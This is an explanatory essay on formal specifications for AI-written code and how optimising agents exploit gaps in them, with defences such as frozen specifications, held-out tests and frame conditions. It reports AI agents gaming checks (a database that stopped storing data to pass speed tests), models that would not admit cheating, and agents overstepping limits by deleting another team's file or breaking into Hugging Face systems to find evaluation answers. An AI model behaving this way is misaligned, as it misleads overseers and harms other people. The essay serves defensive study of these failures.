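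Short specifications can be difficult too. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the numbers that two lists, A and B, have in common:

```
∀ x:  x ∈ result → x ∈ A and x ∈ B
no number occurs twice in the result
```

Expert reviewers had labelled one specification "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. The specification allows only shared numbers in the result, and its arrow should point both ways so that the result must also include all of them. Automated tests found the mistake. In Donaldson's experience, writing specifications is harder than suggested by an older essay he mentions, which describes the mathematics of specification as easy enough for any practising engineer.

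AI reviewers also have trouble spotting faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models judging AI-written specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

Developers in the TiCoder study found that reading code is not easy either. None of these studies gave some people the specification and others the code, so they don't show which is easier to judge. A fair comparison would put the same misunderstanding in both and count how many readers of each notice it.

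Until someone does this, the best guide is the kind of task. A specification is easiest to read when it describes only the result, such as "no number in the list is larger". It is much less helpful when it has to repeat the method. For example, one problem in VeriContest is to reverse the digits of a number and return 0 if the result is too large. The specification that Serbanuta and colleagues wrote for it is a short program that builds up the reversed number digit by digit, as the original code does. A person who overlooks a special case in one could easily overlook it in the other.

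Sometimes it is better to read the output than to review a specification. A traveller can look at one itinerary and see that the hotel booking starts a day early, which takes far less time than reviewing a formula for all possible trips. People can also recognise a clear summary or a tactful email without being able to define either.

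## What happens when an AI optimises against the specification?

A gap in a specification does little damage when faulty outputs get through it only by accident. A careless programmer could make thousands of different mistakes in a payment program, but few would be ones that the missing clause would have caught. An AI system that keeps trying until an output passes is more dangerous, because the checker rejects all its faulty outputs except the ones the gap lets through.

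*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from honest error. A rare timing fault that the tests happen to miss is an honest error. It is reward hacking when an AI makes a program faster by removing the locks that stop two threads from changing the same data, and the tests still pass. An AI that favours whatever scores best can do this without intending to deceive.

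### One attempt and thousands of attempts

Suppose a checker accepts one in 10,000 of the faulty outputs that a system produces. If the system makes n independent faulty attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ:

| Faulty attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A system that makes 50,000 attempts is much more likely to find a gap in the specification than people who test it on a few thousand wrong outputs.

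The danger also depends on how hard the task is. Let g be the chance that an attempt is good, and b the chance that it is faulty but passes anyway. If the system stops at the first output that passes, the chance that this output is faulty is b/(g + b). With b at one in 10,000:

| Chance that an attempt is good | Chance that the accepted output is faulty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
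| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 0 (the task is impossible) | 100% |

The same specification can therefore be safe for easy tasks and nearly useless for very hard ones.

These figures assume blind guessing, but feedback makes the search much faster. If an output must get five features right, with ten options for each, a blind search may take 100,000 tries, but ten are enough if the checker reports which features are wrong. Krentsel and colleagues point out that every error message, score and review comment reveals more about what the evaluation rewards.

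### The database that didn't store its data

A well-known example is a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The example comes from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), and *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells it from a conference talk. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues had AI agents build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. They chose them partly because the correctness check is so simple that they expected agents to be unable to fake an improvement.

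After about 12 rounds without progress, the program's speed rose about sixfold. The program passed its correctness checks, but the jump surprised a human reviewer, who read the code. The program never stored the values. The test data followed a pattern, so it could compute each value instead.

Krentsel and colleagues trace this to two gaps. The requirements didn't include keeping whatever values users supply, and the tests used predictable values even though real users store arbitrary ones. They add that a formal proof would not have closed either gap, because it would cover only the stated requirements and modelled conditions.

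That is true in general, but a suitable specification would have caught this particular program:

```
∀ keys k, values v:  after put(k, v), and until the next put to k,  get(k) = v
```

In one of the team's examples, each value is 100 bytes long. A program that keeps fewer than 100 bytes per value can't tell all possible values apart, so it must return the wrong result for some of them, and the AI could not have proved the clause for such a program. But if the specification had covered only values that follow the test pattern, the AI could have proved the clause for a program that stores nothing.

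Even with a complete proof of correctness, optimisation can exploit whatever the proof doesn't cover. Lao and Trummer (2026), in *GenDB-V*, had AI agents write database engines and prove that the engines return a permitted result for every valid database. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), a post by an AI agent called Foma, discusses a criticism of the first version of *GenDB-V*. The proofs held, but some of the speed depended on how the benchmark's public data generator numbers its rows. On other data the engine would still be correct but could be much slower. Lao conceded that the claims about speed had been too broad.

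In the revised paper, the code was at first very slow in 79% of runs on databases that the agents had built to expose its weaknesses, and in 24% of runs on databases that the researchers had created separately. After the agents made the code more robust, it was the fastest system overall on both sets. The proofs were still useful, because a rival method that relied on tests gave wrong answers for 16 of 28 query templates.

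### How often do agents cheat?

The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that one test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. These are some of the results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

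| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The range suggests that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in capable models, but it doesn't show how often an agent would get a faulty output past a formal check. An agent can't tamper with the scoring if it has no access to the checker, and a proof checker rejects an invalid proof however often the agent cheats elsewhere. But checking the output against a specification wouldn't detect some of the behaviour that Gray Swan counts, such as crossing a boundary on the way to a correct result.

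Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat in about 80 of 10,000 runs. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a warning that such behaviour is a bad sign for higher-stakes settings.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks given by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work passing the visible tests would count. Those experiments covered 20,111 agents based on six models.

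### Where can the pressure act?

A sound proof rules out outputs that break the specification within the world model. An optimising system can therefore get a bad output accepted only through a fault in one of the things the proof relies on:

- **The success specification.** If it measures something close to the goal but not the goal itself, the system may improve the measurement and neglect the goal. Krentsel and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot that earns points for the amount of dust it collects. It could score highest by dumping the dirt and sweeping it up again.
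- **The world model.** A system can benefit from any difference between the model and reality, as the database did from the predictable test data. The error doesn't have to be large if it happens to make one bad output look excellent.
- **The checker.** A bug that honest users would never meet can matter a great deal under a systematic search. The bugs that AI systems found in Lean's kernel show that such searches can succeed.

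A weak success specification is probably the most common problem, because a company may write a new one for every product, while checkers are small programs that many people share and try to break. World models can also contain large errors, particularly for physical systems.

### Evidence that AI systems don't always take the shortcut

Not every system exploits the gaps available to it. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to formalise about 30 pages of unreviewed arguments about one of its products. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal reports that the team never caught Claude taking a shortcut that would compromise the verification. In some cases a mistake had made the formal theorem weaker than the one in the paper, but Claude proved the stronger version even though the weaker one would have been easier.

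The trouble came from honest errors in the definitions and theorem statements, which Claude had also drafted. It modelled attackers as having too little information and mixed up the order of "for every" and "there is". For example, "every patient has a doctor" does not mean "one doctor treats every patient". Dalal now recommends that people write the definitions and statements by hand and use the AI only for proofs.

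In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) also looked for signs that an AI would fit its code to the visible tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services five times each, and all 15 programs passed hidden tests as well.

Both results fit the calculation above. Succinct's paper already contained arguments for Claude to follow, and the three services were small and precisely specified, so a good attempt was likely. In the database case, the agents had run out of easy improvements before the shortcut appeared. Success on tasks with a clear honest solution is therefore weak evidence about tasks where one is hard to find or doesn't exist.

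### Which defences work?

**Locking the specification before the AI starts prevents the AI from weakening it.** In GenDB-V, a conventional program translates each database query into a formal specification before the agents start. The agents can read the specification files but can't edit them, and a separate system checks the proofs. Comparator protects the statement of a mathematical theorem in a similar way. This protection adds little overhead once the system exists.

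Freezing the specification doesn't supply missing requirements. Liu and colleagues found that each new attempt to increase speed could reveal another requirement that nobody had written down. They used a separate AI auditor to look for suspicious improvements and add tests. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the specification during each run, let people revise it between runs, and then repeat the work under the new version.

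An AI that writes both the program and the tests may leave the same case out of both, so it helps to have a separate checker write tests too. Sion and April planted 46 faults to measure this. Tests by the AI that wrote the program detected 85.1% of them on average. A second copy of the same model wrote tests from the specification before seeing the program, then added more. Its tests detected 95.4%. The first copy saw only examples of failures and never the second copy's tests, so it couldn't tailor the program to them.

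A model from another company, GPT-5.5, detected 85.1% in the second role, no more than the builder. This suggests that a fresh start can matter more than using another company's model, although GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task, since the study compared only one pair of models. But if both models receive a specification that omits a clause the user wanted, neither can detect the omission.

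Separation can also lead to correct programs being blocked. A release rule based on all of the second copy's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases, partly because the researchers' software couldn't run some of the tests. With that fault repaired, the rule would still have blocked a correct program in eight cases.

The US standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test with information it wasn't supposed to have. Tests and answers therefore need to be kept where the agent can't reach them. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a final evaluation on data that played no part in development. For the database, that would mean values with no pattern to exploit.

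Held-out tests become less reliable when people reuse them. If a test misses 1% of faulty programs and an AI submits 300 different faulty programs, the chance that at least one passes is 95%. A sound proof checker doesn't have this weakness for properties in the specification, because no number of attempts will produce a valid proof of a false statement.

When several agents share their work, they can copy a cheat even after it has been rejected. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, and most copied a cheat when its only label was "rejected". Seeing an accepted cheat raised the rate of later cheating on a new problem to 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. Rejected cheats should go to the people who maintain the specification and be kept out of the agents' shared record.

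**Shrinking the trusted base** gives a search fewer places to find an error. Suppose one line in 10,000 contains an exploitable mistake. A trusted base of 26,000 lines then has a 93% chance of containing at least one, compared with 39% for 5,000 lines. The rate is invented, but the smaller base would still be less likely to contain a mistake if the rate were different. People can also examine 5,000 lines more thoroughly. Independent checkers reduce the risk further.

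Cutting clauses from the specification to save lines would be a mistake, however, because it would open new gaps.

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how these defences can make optimisation useful. AI agents repeatedly changed the compression program lean-zip to make it faster, and after each change Lean rechecked that decompression restores the original data. Lean-zip eventually compressed 212 megabytes of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust. The agents could try risky ideas because the proof would fail if a change lost any data. But lean-zip used more memory, which the proof didn't limit.

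### Harms that the specification doesn't mention

An AI's program can have side effects that the specification doesn't mention, and extra memory use is a mild example. Liu and colleagues gave an agent a budget of 8 gigabytes for another database. The agent's program used all 8 while idle, and during the evaluation it ran out of memory within 30 seconds. The agent had followed its instructions, but an experienced engineer would have left some memory free. After the team added a requirement for spare memory, the agent left about 15% of the memory free.

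Even the simplest specifications leave out a great deal. Krentsel and colleagues consider a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. People can specify the right sum for every pair of inputs and prove that the circuit always gives it. The proof doesn't cover how long the circuit takes, how much power it uses or whether it works when hot. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore wants people to name the verified properties instead of using the phrase "formally verified software".

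An AI can also cause harm while producing a good output. Faisal describes an agent in Gray Swan's tests that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This result would satisfy a specification that requires only more free space.

Formal methods offer a partial answer called a frame condition, which states what must stay the same:

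```
∀ files f:  in_use(f) → after(f) = before(f)
```

In words, the agent must not change any file that somebody is using. The clause protects every such file without listing the ways an agent might damage one. A stricter version would forbid changes to anything outside the agent's own folder. But a frame condition covers only what the world model describes. If that model describes files but not network connections, the agent could meet the condition and still send a confidential file to a stranger.

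In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A checker that examined only their answers would have accepted any correct answer, however they got it. The evaluation relied on the false assumption that its environment was isolated. Preventing such harm requires limits on what the agent can do while it works. Lorica recommends removing an agent's credentials or blocking its network access, because an instruction not to use them is much weaker.
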